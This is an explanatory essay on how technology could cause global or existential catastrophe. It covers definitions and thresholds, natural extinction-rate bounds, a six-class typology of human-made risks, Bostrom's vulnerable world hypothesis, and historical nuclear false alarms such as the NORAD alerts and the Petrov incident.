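# How technology could destroy humanity: by accident, on purpose or through ignorance

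## What counts as a catastrophe for humanity?

A global catastrophe is an event that severely damages human life across the world. It can have a natural cause, such as a very large volcanic eruption or a new disease. Human technology can also cause one by mistake (for example, if a false alarm sets off a nuclear war), on purpose (through war or attack), or through an effect that nobody had understood. Industrial chemicals thinned the ozone layer in this last way, weakening the band of gas high in the atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light.

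In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) called the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, the first human-made threat to the whole species. He argued that before the mid-twentieth century, the only significant threat of that kind was probably a collision with a large comet or asteroid. Researchers who study such threats use the terms global catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe, and it is easy to confuse figures for one with figures for another.

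### Three different disasters

The website for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, gives two markers for how severe a global catastrophe has to be. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or causes 10 billion dollars in losses, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, counts, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. The institute deliberately left the exact cut-off between the two open, though later writers often treat the larger figures as the threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, also cites the Global Challenges Foundation's much higher threshold, the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

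The choice of threshold affects how common global catastrophes appear to be. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. COVID-19 also meets the lower threshold. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) cites an academic estimate of 12.7 million deaths by January 2022. Someone who uses the lower threshold can therefore call global catastrophes a regular part of modern life, even though no event in the past hundred years has met the higher one.

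Extinction is the death of every human being, and it is far harder to cause than either kind of global catastrophe. The disaster would have to reach people in all the environments where humans live, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and defeat every attempt to respond. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people, but judges that such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. More than six tenths of the population would die, and about 3 billion people would remain alive.

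Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes cases in which humanity survives but suffers such a loss. A war or pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds advanced civilisation. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take control of the whole world permanently. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling replace *Homo sapiens*. The species would have ended, but from an impartial point of view this need not be a catastrophe.

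It is hard to know in practice whether a catastrophe is permanent. As Greaves points out, people living just after a global takeover could not be certain that it would last, however likely that seemed. Nobody can observe that a collapse was final until no time is left for a recovery. Nearly all direct evidence about catastrophes therefore comes from survivable ones, such as that of 1918, where historians can count the dead.

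### Scope and severity

Bostrom measures the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He combines scope and intensity into a grid of six cells and gives an example in each.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
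| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential catastrophe |

A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, a life sentence in prison would qualify. An endurable harm is one that people can recover from, or at least find ways to cope with. Thinning of the ozone layer is global because it affects everyone on Earth, and Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could get through it. Endurable harms can still be severe, and he includes among them a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years.

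The boundary between the columns matters because societies learned to deal with epidemics, industrial accidents and earthquakes largely by trial and error, over many repetitions. That works for endurable harms, though people suffer terribly in the process. It cannot work for a harm that is both global and terminal, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. The grid is still coarse, since a worldwide recession and the death of half of humanity could both fall in the same cell as damage to the ozone layer. This is one reason to keep numerical thresholds alongside the grid.

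### Danger relative to what people know

The grid leaves out probability, and it is not obvious whose estimate of probability should count. Before the first atomic test, some people were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a real existential risk because people have to decide by what they know at the time. Similarly, someone who points a revolver at a friend without checking whether it is loaded takes a risk with the friend's life, even if the chamber turns out to be empty.

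This need not make risk a matter of opinion. Greaves discusses what philosophers call evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. It varies with the person and the date, because evidence does, but a person can still get it wrong by misreading their evidence. On this understanding, a risk can fall to nothing because someone has finished a calculation, even though nothing else in the world has changed.

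The opposite case, in which a risk looks negligible but the harm is coming anyway, is more troubling. Manufacturers sold the chemicals that attack the ozone layer for decades before anyone had good grounds to suspect them. Greaves also considers a notion of probability that fits such cases better, the chance implied by a true description of the world at the ordinary, visible scale, whether or not anyone could have known that description. Her concern is how to define existential catastrophe, but the distinction is useful well beyond that. Evidential probability is the right standard for judging whether a decision was reckless, while the chance in the world explains how careful people can cause a disaster. Bostrom allows for such disasters by including "something unforeseen" in his list of ways humanity might end, since it would be foolish to assume that anyone has already thought of all the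 serious ones.

### The natural baseline

To judge how much danger technology adds, we need to know roughly how much there was without it. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can measure its rate directly. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked instead from how long humans have survived. Their method covers every natural hazard at once, including any that scientists have yet to discover.

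The model assumes a constant yearly rate of extinction from natural causes, μ, so the probability of surviving for at least *t* years is e^(−μt). Long survival is improbable if the rate is high, so it is evidence against high rates. The genus *Homo*, which includes *Homo sapiens* and extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus*, is about 2 million years old. If its yearly chance of extinction had always been 1 in 870,000, its chance of lasting this long would have been e^(−2,000,000/870,000), or about one in ten. Higher rates would make its survival even less likely, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

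One chance in ten is a weak standard for ruling out a rate. If we exclude only rates that would have given the genus a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, its ceiling rises to 1 in 140,000 a year. The 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* alone gives a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 by the one-in-ten standard and 1 in 14,000 by the one-in-a-million standard. The genus figure also calls for some caution, because *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* both died out while the genus carried on, so its record is not quite that of a species. And the highest mammal estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use as a cross-check, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 a year, slightly above the genus ceiling of 1 in 870,000 by the one-in-ten standard. The safest reading is that the real rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and that 1 in 870,000 is the most optimistic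 of the ceilings. The real rate could be far lower than any of them.

Survivorship bias may distort this evidence. Only a species that has survived can date its own fossils, so perhaps any species that did so would find a long record of survival, however high its risk of extinction had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long early humans needed to become capable of science. If that step could happen by chance at any moment, the bias at most roughly doubles the ceilings on the extinction rate. This is because, where extinction rates are very high, the few lineages that reach science do so unusually early and therefore look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if science needed a nearly fixed span of close to 200,000 years, with almost no possibility of an early start. The researchers consider that implausible, and note that some African communities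 showed modern behaviour, such as artwork and advanced tools, more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Baum has a different objection to the inference. It holds only for risks that have stayed constant or declined, and people's vulnerability to natural hazards has changed even if the hazards themselves have not. Solar storms are his clearest example. For almost all of human history, a moderate one harmed nobody. The storm of 1859 disrupted the telegraph, and a similar storm now could damage power networks, pipelines and satellites, with losses that some studies put in the trillions of dollars. Estimates of how often such storms arrive range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Disease is a second example. A lethal infection in the distant past might have wiped out one isolated band of people without spreading further, leaving no trace for archaeologists,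 but the same infection today could spread through air travel. Even a small asteroid might now do enormous harm if a government mistook the explosion for a nuclear attack.

The objection is strongest when the record of human survival is used to judge disasters short of extinction. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so 2 million years of survival are almost no evidence about whether it could collapse. Natural disasters on this lesser scale are also frequent. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on sea-level rise, very large eruptions, pandemics and the magnetic storms that the Sun causes on Earth, gives each of them an average return period of a few hundred years at most. Baum accepts that natural disasters which nobody could survive must be very rare, and claims only that some of the other natural risks may be larger than people have thought.

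Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipate part of this. They calculate that for natural disease to carry a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the original risk by a factor of 14 to 870. Most of the danger would then come from the modern conditions. Both sides attribute the added danger to what humans have built, so they disagree less than they seem to.

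Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence that technologies less than a century old are safe. Baum applies a rule of thumb for events that have never occurred, which sets the yearly probability at 1 divided by three times the number of years without one. Two hundred thousand years without extinction give about 2 in a million. The 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper give about 4 in 1,000. The larger figure reflects the shortness of the record rather than anything specific to nuclear weapons, because the rule gives the same answer for anything invented in 1945, however harmless. By the survival formula, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving those 77 years even if the risk of extinction had been 3 per cent every year. For a technology ten years old, a yearly risk of about 20 per cent would give the same chance of survival.

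Any estimate for a new technology therefore has to rest on something other than humanity's survival so far, usually an argument about how the disaster would unfold. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough example. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that single year would have been more than four times their most conservative upper limit for all natural causes combined. The "one in a thousand" is an assumption and Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement, so the example shows how easily a human-made risk could exceed the natural ones but doesn't establish that it did.

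### Knowledge and intention

Unlike an asteroid impact, a disaster caused by a laboratory, an army or a chemical company has people behind it, and how it unfolds depends on whether they knew that their activity could cause the harm and whether they meant it to. These differences also affect how to prevent it. The same virus might escape through a torn glove or be carried out of the building by a terrorist. It would kill in the same way, but better gloves wouldn't stop the terrorist, and the threat of punishment would do little to prevent an accidental tear. Neither measure helps with a substance that everyone wrongly believes to be harmless, because someone must first discover the danger.

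It is not always easy to establish what people knew and what they intended. Bostrom warns that the line between accident and design can blur. For example, a state that keeps a large nuclear arsenal on hair-trigger alert has chosen to risk an accidental war, though it does not intend the war itself, and it may even want its rivals to see the risk. Even so, knowledge and intention, together with how many people it takes to do the harm, are enough to sort human-made dangers into six classes.

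## How are technological dangers sorted by what people knew and meant?

The simplest way to sort these dangers is by whether anybody meant to do harm. In *Our final hour*, the astronomer Rees (2003) grouped the threats to humanity as terror, error and environmental disaster. In the article *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), he explained why he paired terror with error: if millions of people each had the power to destroy the world, one person's irrational act or mistake would be enough to do it.

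Bostrom had made a similar distinction a year earlier. He used "bang" for a fairly sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life, through either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction. But his list of possible bangs includes runaway global warming, which fits neither description well, because people burn coal and oil on purpose, though without meaning to destroy anything.

Rees's category of environmental disaster can include global warming, but it is based on what is harmed, while terror and error differ in what people intended. People can damage the environment by mistake or on purpose, and they may or may not know they are doing it.

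### Six classes

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) classify risks by how prevention fails. People tend to give up activities that visibly hurt them, so an activity that ends in catastrophe must have escaped this check. Either nobody foresaw the harm, people knew it was possible and went ahead without wanting it, or they wanted it. Each case can involve few people or very many, which gives six classes. Natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, are separate because nobody has to start them.

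| Class | Who causes the harm | What they know and intend | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen risk | Few people | They do not know that their activity could cause the harm | A physics experiment starts a destructive process that nobody suspected |
| Accident risk | Few people | They foresaw the harm as possible and do not intend it | A fault in a warning system starts a nuclear war |
| Malicious risk | Few people | They intend widespread harm | Terrorists release an engineered virus |
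| Latent risk | Very many people | They do not know that their activity causes the harm | Industry uses asbestos widely before anyone knows that it damages health |
| Commons risk | Very many people | They know of the harm, do not intend it and fail to stop together | Countries go on burning fossil fuels although they know that this warms the climate |
| Conflict risk | Large groups, such as states | They harm each other on purpose | A conventional war escalates into a nuclear one |

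Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place the boundary between dangers caused by few people and those caused by many somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million people, and accept that a danger close to it would have features of both kinds. They think this overlap matters little because most plausible dangers lie far from the boundary. One company or military unit could cause an accident, while changing the climate takes the population of a major power or of the whole world.

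Whether people knew a harm was possible and whether they intended it are separate questions, so there could be four combinations of answers. The scheme has only three because nobody can intend a harm without knowing that it is possible. Malicious risk includes groups that want to do widespread damage but don't want to end the species, since a contagious virus could spread much further than the people who released it had planned.

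The harm from a latent risk has to be indirect or slow to appear, because when very many people do something dangerous, somebody will normally notice. Asbestos met this condition, but it never threatened humanity's survival, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues know of no past latent risk that did.

### Where accident, intention and ignorance run out

Accident, intention and ignorance account for five of the six classes, all except commons risk. Someone who drives to work can know that exhaust gases warm the climate. The driver does not want a warmer climate, and the engine has not malfunctioned. Staying at home would cost a day's pay and make no measurable difference to the temperature. Hundreds of millions of other drivers can reason the same way, and their combined emissions warm the climate.

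Better equipment and training can prevent accidents because the people in charge want to avoid them and have control of the machinery. A commons risk is not a kind of accident, because nobody controls the outcome, even though everyone may want to avoid it. People who already know about the harm need a way to stop together, such as a treaty or a tax, because more information won't be enough.

States at war usually harm each other to gain or protect something, rather than for the sake of destruction. There may be a settlement that would leave both sides better off, but they fail to reach it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore see failed cooperation as a cause of both commons and conflict risks, even though the harm is deliberate only in conflict.

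### How a danger changes class

An engineered pathogen can fall into any of the three classes that involve few people. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice. They produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but if equally innocent work had produced a human virus with the same properties, that virus would have been an unseen risk.

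The researchers soon published their result. After that, anyone who repeated the work would have known what it could produce, so an escape would have been an accident risk. A terrorist's use of the finding to make a weapon would have been a malicious risk. Publication allowed other laboratories to take precautions, but it also allowed people who wanted to do harm to learn what was possible.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, were a latent danger until scientists explained the effect. They then became a commons risk, even though people still made and used them in the same way. Each country kept the benefit of its own production and shared the damage with everyone else. Governments eventually agreed to phase out CFCs under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

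Fossil fuels have only partly followed the same path. Industry burned them on a large scale for many decades before people realised that this contributed to climate change. The warming that scientists now expect is a commons risk. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the climate may be more sensitive than expected, and that continued burning could set off a catastrophic shift. In that case, burning fossil fuels would belong to both classes, because people would have known about the moderate harm but not the extreme one.

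### Sorting by what breaks

Disasters that start in different ways can kill people in the same way. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts dangers by how the damage unfolds. It covers disasters that could kill a significant part of humanity, whether or not anyone survives. It describes each one by the critical system it damages, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that allow both to happen. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper's examples range from the cells of the body to food supplies and electricity networks.

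For example, a large asteroid might cause a global catastrophe because nobody had the technology to deflect it. The atmosphere would spread dust from the impact around the world, leaving too little sunlight for crops, and the global food system would fail.

An asteroid impact, a very large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause famine. Sorting by origin separates the first two, which are natural risks, from nuclear war, which is a risk from accident or conflict. Avin and colleagues group all three together, which makes it easier to see that ways of producing food without sunlight would help in each case. These methods may therefore deserve more attention than they would get from someone who studied only asteroids or only nuclear war.

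Avin and colleagues' method is less helpful for preventing disasters. Their table matching dangers to systems and spread mechanisms lists a natural pandemic as a single entry, though it might have begun because governments spent too little on monitoring disease in animals or because a virus escaped from a laboratory. They recognise that these origins call for different policies. A full table of prevention failures would separate them, but Avin and colleagues found it difficult to produce because each disaster divides into so many versions. Sorting dangers by knowledge and intention makes this distinction at once, with much less detail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, which seems right because knowing a disaster's origin helps more with prevention, while knowing which system it damages helps more with preparing to survive it.

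### Four ways for the world to be vulnerable

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, looks for technologies that would make disaster extremely likely if society stayed organised roughly as it is. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. He considers this an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

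"By default" refers to what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate on global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation far short of extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts for over a decade.

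| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's imagined example | Nearest of the six classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Malicious risk |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear power can strike first and expect to escape serious retaliation | Conflict risk |
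| 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Greenhouse gases warm the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Commons risk |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and using it leads by default to unintended devastation | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical form of nuclear matter | Unseen risk |

The match with the six classes is only approximate, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count how many people it takes to cause a disaster, whereas type 1 depends on how many people are able to cause one. Suppose that a million people could each devastate civilisation alone, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that at least one of them does it that year is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. If only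 a hundred people had the ability, the probability would be about 1 in 10,000. Both cases are malicious risks, but disaster is far more likely in the first because the dangerous technology has spread to more people.

The amount of harm one attack can do also matters. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities might escape destruction, so civilisation might not be vulnerable in his sense. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

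Bostrom also separates bad luck from rivalry, which the six classes do not. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would add nothing to the explosion. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the first atomic test really could have ignited the atmosphere and an equally easy mistake had hidden the danger.

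In one version of this story, the scientists of 1945 know that there is a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and that settling the matter would take ten more years of study. They might still go ahead, for fear that Nazi Germany would otherwise get the bomb first. Of the six classes, this is an accident risk, because they foresee the possible harm but don't intend it. Bostrom assigns it to type 2a because the rivalry gives them a reason to accept the danger. He reserves type 0 for cases in which people would have gone ahead even if they could coordinate, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. Better calculations could prevent a type 0 disaster, but these scientists already know the odds and need a way to make their rivals wait too.

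Some dangers are hard to place among Bostrom's types. A virus might escape from a careful laboratory that has no rivals, but one such accident would not show that the technology leads to devastation by default. Latent risks are also hard to classify. CFCs are potent greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone, and Bostrom imagines a world in which industry used far more of them and their effect on the climate was delayed. He offers this as a variation on type 2b, but his own test brings it closer to type 0, because even a perfectly coordinated world would have kept making CFCs while nobody knew about the effect.

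### Border cases

It can be impossible to find out how a disaster began or what anyone intended. Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. After the deadline, the online magazine UnHerd reported that the bet was still unsettled. COVID-19 had killed millions of people by then, but it would count only if the virus had come from a laboratory or an attack rather than spreading naturally from animals.

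Even when investigators know the cause, accident risk covers very different kinds of conduct. It includes both a laboratory that takes every known precaution and one that stops maintaining its air filters to save money. Negligence can also involve a whole institution. Avin and colleagues discuss the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. This created conflicts of interest without anyone having to intend an accident.

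In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) divide such cases more finely. They argue that researchers have concentrated too much on hazards, the outside events that threaten people, and too little on the weaknesses that make people vulnerable. Some weaknesses follow from human nature or from where and when people live. Others exist because people failed to act, acted badly, or created them on purpose. Poor supervision of a power station belongs to the second group, and someone could have corrected it whether or not an earthquake ever came. Their approach can identify negligence before any disaster, while the six classes describe only the activity that sets one off.

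Wilful ignorance is harder to place. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat a danger as unseen if the people who run the activity are substantially unaware of it, even if they have suspicions or other people know. If the managers of a chemical company suspect that their product is dangerous and decide not to test it, the danger may still count as unseen, or as latent if the product's many users cause the harm. The usual remedy for ignorance is research, but these managers have chosen to avoid it. Punishing only people who knew of the danger would reward the managers for not finding out, so it would be more useful to judge them by what they could easily have discovered. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also note that blame in general discourages people from taking risks but gives them a reason to hide the risks they have taken.

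Another border case is a state that deliberately risks an accidental war, hoping that its opponent will back down rather than share the danger. Bostrom's 2002 paper quotes a phrase for this, a "threat that leaves something to chance". Offering the state a safer control system would not solve the problem, because the state would refuse it. For prevention, this danger belongs with conflict risk, since only a change in relations between the rivals would remove the reason for the threat.

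A deliberate war can also start from a false belief. If an early-warning system malfunctions, the leaders of a nuclear power may think enemy missiles are on their way and order a launch in response, intending to kill very large numbers of people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class such a war as an accident. A good argument for this is that nobody would have launched without the false alarm.

The same argument could make almost any war an accident, however, because leaders often misjudge their enemies' intentions and might have stayed at peace had they understood them. Looking at what the false belief was about helps separate these cases. If a computer reported an attack that was not happening, better equipment or a few more minutes to check could have prevented the war, but fixing the computer would not have corrected leaders who wrongly expected an attack next month. The two errors can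 also occur together, since leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm.

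## Could a nuclear war start by mistake?

A nuclear war could start by mistake in two ways. In an accidental or unauthorised launch, the safeguards on a weapon fail, and it flies or explodes without an order from the country's leaders. In an inadvertent attack, the leaders give the order because they wrongly believe that the other side has already fired. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) draws this distinction and models the inadvertent kind. Locks and codes on the weapons help prevent an accidental launch, but they can't stop an inadvertent attack, because the order is genuine.

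### From a sensor to a launch

The American warning system is the best documented, partly because some of its failures became public. After false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explained how the system worked. Satellites would detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and radars on the ground would then track the missile. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so something that fools one should not fool the other.

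NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analysed the data and shared its results with three other command posts. If something looked suspicious, duty officers held a missile display conference to work out what the sensors had seen. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, more senior people joined a threat assessment conference, and forces began to protect themselves, for instance by starting the bombers' engines. Only the third step, a missile attack conference, involved the president, who would decide whether to fire back.

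Nearly all alarms ended at the first step, a display conference. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have been threatening. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in the same period. No missile attack conference had ever been held by then, and in 2013 Barrett and colleagues still knew of none in the United States.

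A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. Checking the warning and reaching the president would use up part of that time. Barrett and colleagues estimate that this leaves up to half an hour for a decision on optimistic assumptions, and practically no time if a submarine fires from close to the coast.

### Launch on warning

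A country could check a warning of nuclear attack by waiting to see whether any weapons explode on its territory. Waiting is only safe if enough weapons and commanders would survive to strike back, and both superpowers feared that a first strike would cut their leaders off from their forces. They therefore developed the ability to fire before the enemy's missiles landed, a practice known broadly as launch on warning. Leaders who rely on it have to act on instrument readings, and they cannot call a ballistic missile back if the readings turn out to be wrong.

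Barrett and colleagues distinguish two versions of launch on warning. Under the stricter one, called launch under attack, satellites and radar must both indicate missiles before leaders consider firing. Under the looser one, launch on warning in the narrow sense, one kind of sensor is enough, which leaves more time for the decision but lets through more false alarms. The model assumes that both countries use the stricter rule in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis. The real rules are uncertain, perhaps because military planners want to keep their opponents unsure.

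A crisis can weaken the checks in other ways. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence (its general assessment of how likely an attack was). Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so a single false alarm from a satellite or radar could be enough. Officers might even take a dead sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs could have disabled it.

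Russian military doctrine similarly allowed a nuclear first strike in response to an attack on key parts of the early-warning system. Conventional weapons can now reach such equipment. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia.

Officers can reasonably take the political situation into account when judging an alarm, but its effect can be very large. Suppose an alarm is a thousand times more likely during a real attack than at any other time. If officers thought beforehand that the chance of an attack was one in a million, the alarm raises it to only about one in a thousand. If a crisis had already raised the chance to one in a hundred, the same alarm from equally reliable sensors makes an attack about ten times as likely as a false alarm.

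### What failed, and what stopped it

The best-known near miss involved a submarine rather than the warning system. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine that carried one nuclear torpedo. It had to surface because its batteries were running out. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. He gave his only public account in a 1997 talk, which the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute, released in translation. He described low-flying aircraft, cannon fire and searchlights that blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky. He said that a captain in this position could have dived and assumed that war had begun, but he did not say that Savitsky had tried to use the nuclear torpedo.

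Other submariners did say so, though their stories conflict. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, by the journalist Mozgovoi (2002), includes an account by Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept unit on B-59. Orlov recalled that Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach Moscow, became furious while the submarine was still submerged and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

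Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, Savitsky took the American signals for an attack and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed this exchange.

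It is also unclear whether Savitsky could have fired. According to the National Security Archive, a security officer on another of the submarines warned the captain that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. In Ketov's version, the two sides failed to communicate, and a calm officer and a blocked stairway prevented the launch.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* rejects as a distortion the popular account that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the U.S. Congress's auditors, the GAO, also attributes the alarm to test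 data in the live system. How the data got there remains unknown. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The false attack appeared at four command centres at once, so it did not look like a local fault, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. At least ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any incoming missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate.

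Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. At 2:26 in the morning on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and bomber crews soon started their engines. Hart and Goldwater traced the alarm to a faulty circuit. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a dummy message to test the lines. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and the circuit changed some zeros to twos. Officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different numbers.

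One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who was on the White House security staff, a military aide phoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and woke him at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the aide raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

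The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since the alarm that day came shortly before three. In a document that the National Security Archive has published, the aide, William Odom, also described monitoring the 3 June conference call.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, in a year when some senior Soviet officials feared that the West would strike first under cover of a NATO exercise. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, as head of the KGB, had made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack.

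That September, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said he distrusted the new system and did not expect the United States to start a war with five missiles. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Others, not Petrov, would have had to decide whether to launch missiles in response. But Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference, which is a more serious stage than a routine check.

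The warning went further on 25 January 1995, reaching President Yeltsin. Russian radar had picked up a Norwegian research rocket, built to study the northern lights, that resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Yeltsin considered an immediate nuclear response but waited, and the rocket came down well away from Russia. The Cold War was over, which must have made an American attack seem less likely. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a warning led an American or Russian leader to consider such a response.

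On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. It flew more than 100 kilometres into the country and crashed without killing anyone. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Better sensors would not have helped, because the missile was real and sensors cannot show whether a launch is intentional. India could have called promptly to explain the accident, but Pakistan complained that it did not. Pakistan did not retaliate, and it helped that the missile was alone, had no warhead and arrived outside a crisis.

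### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that one step leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Extra safety devices can make such a system more dangerous because they add more parts that can interact.

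Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their explanation, known as high-reliability theory, is that these organisations have leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to act on what they see. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend using this research to help prevent accidents that could threaten humanity.

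If high-reliability theory is right about nuclear forces, independent checks should catch errors, and alarms should become rarer as the organisation learns from them. If Perrow is right, unexpected combinations of faults should keep causing new alarms, and the safety measures themselves should cause some of them.

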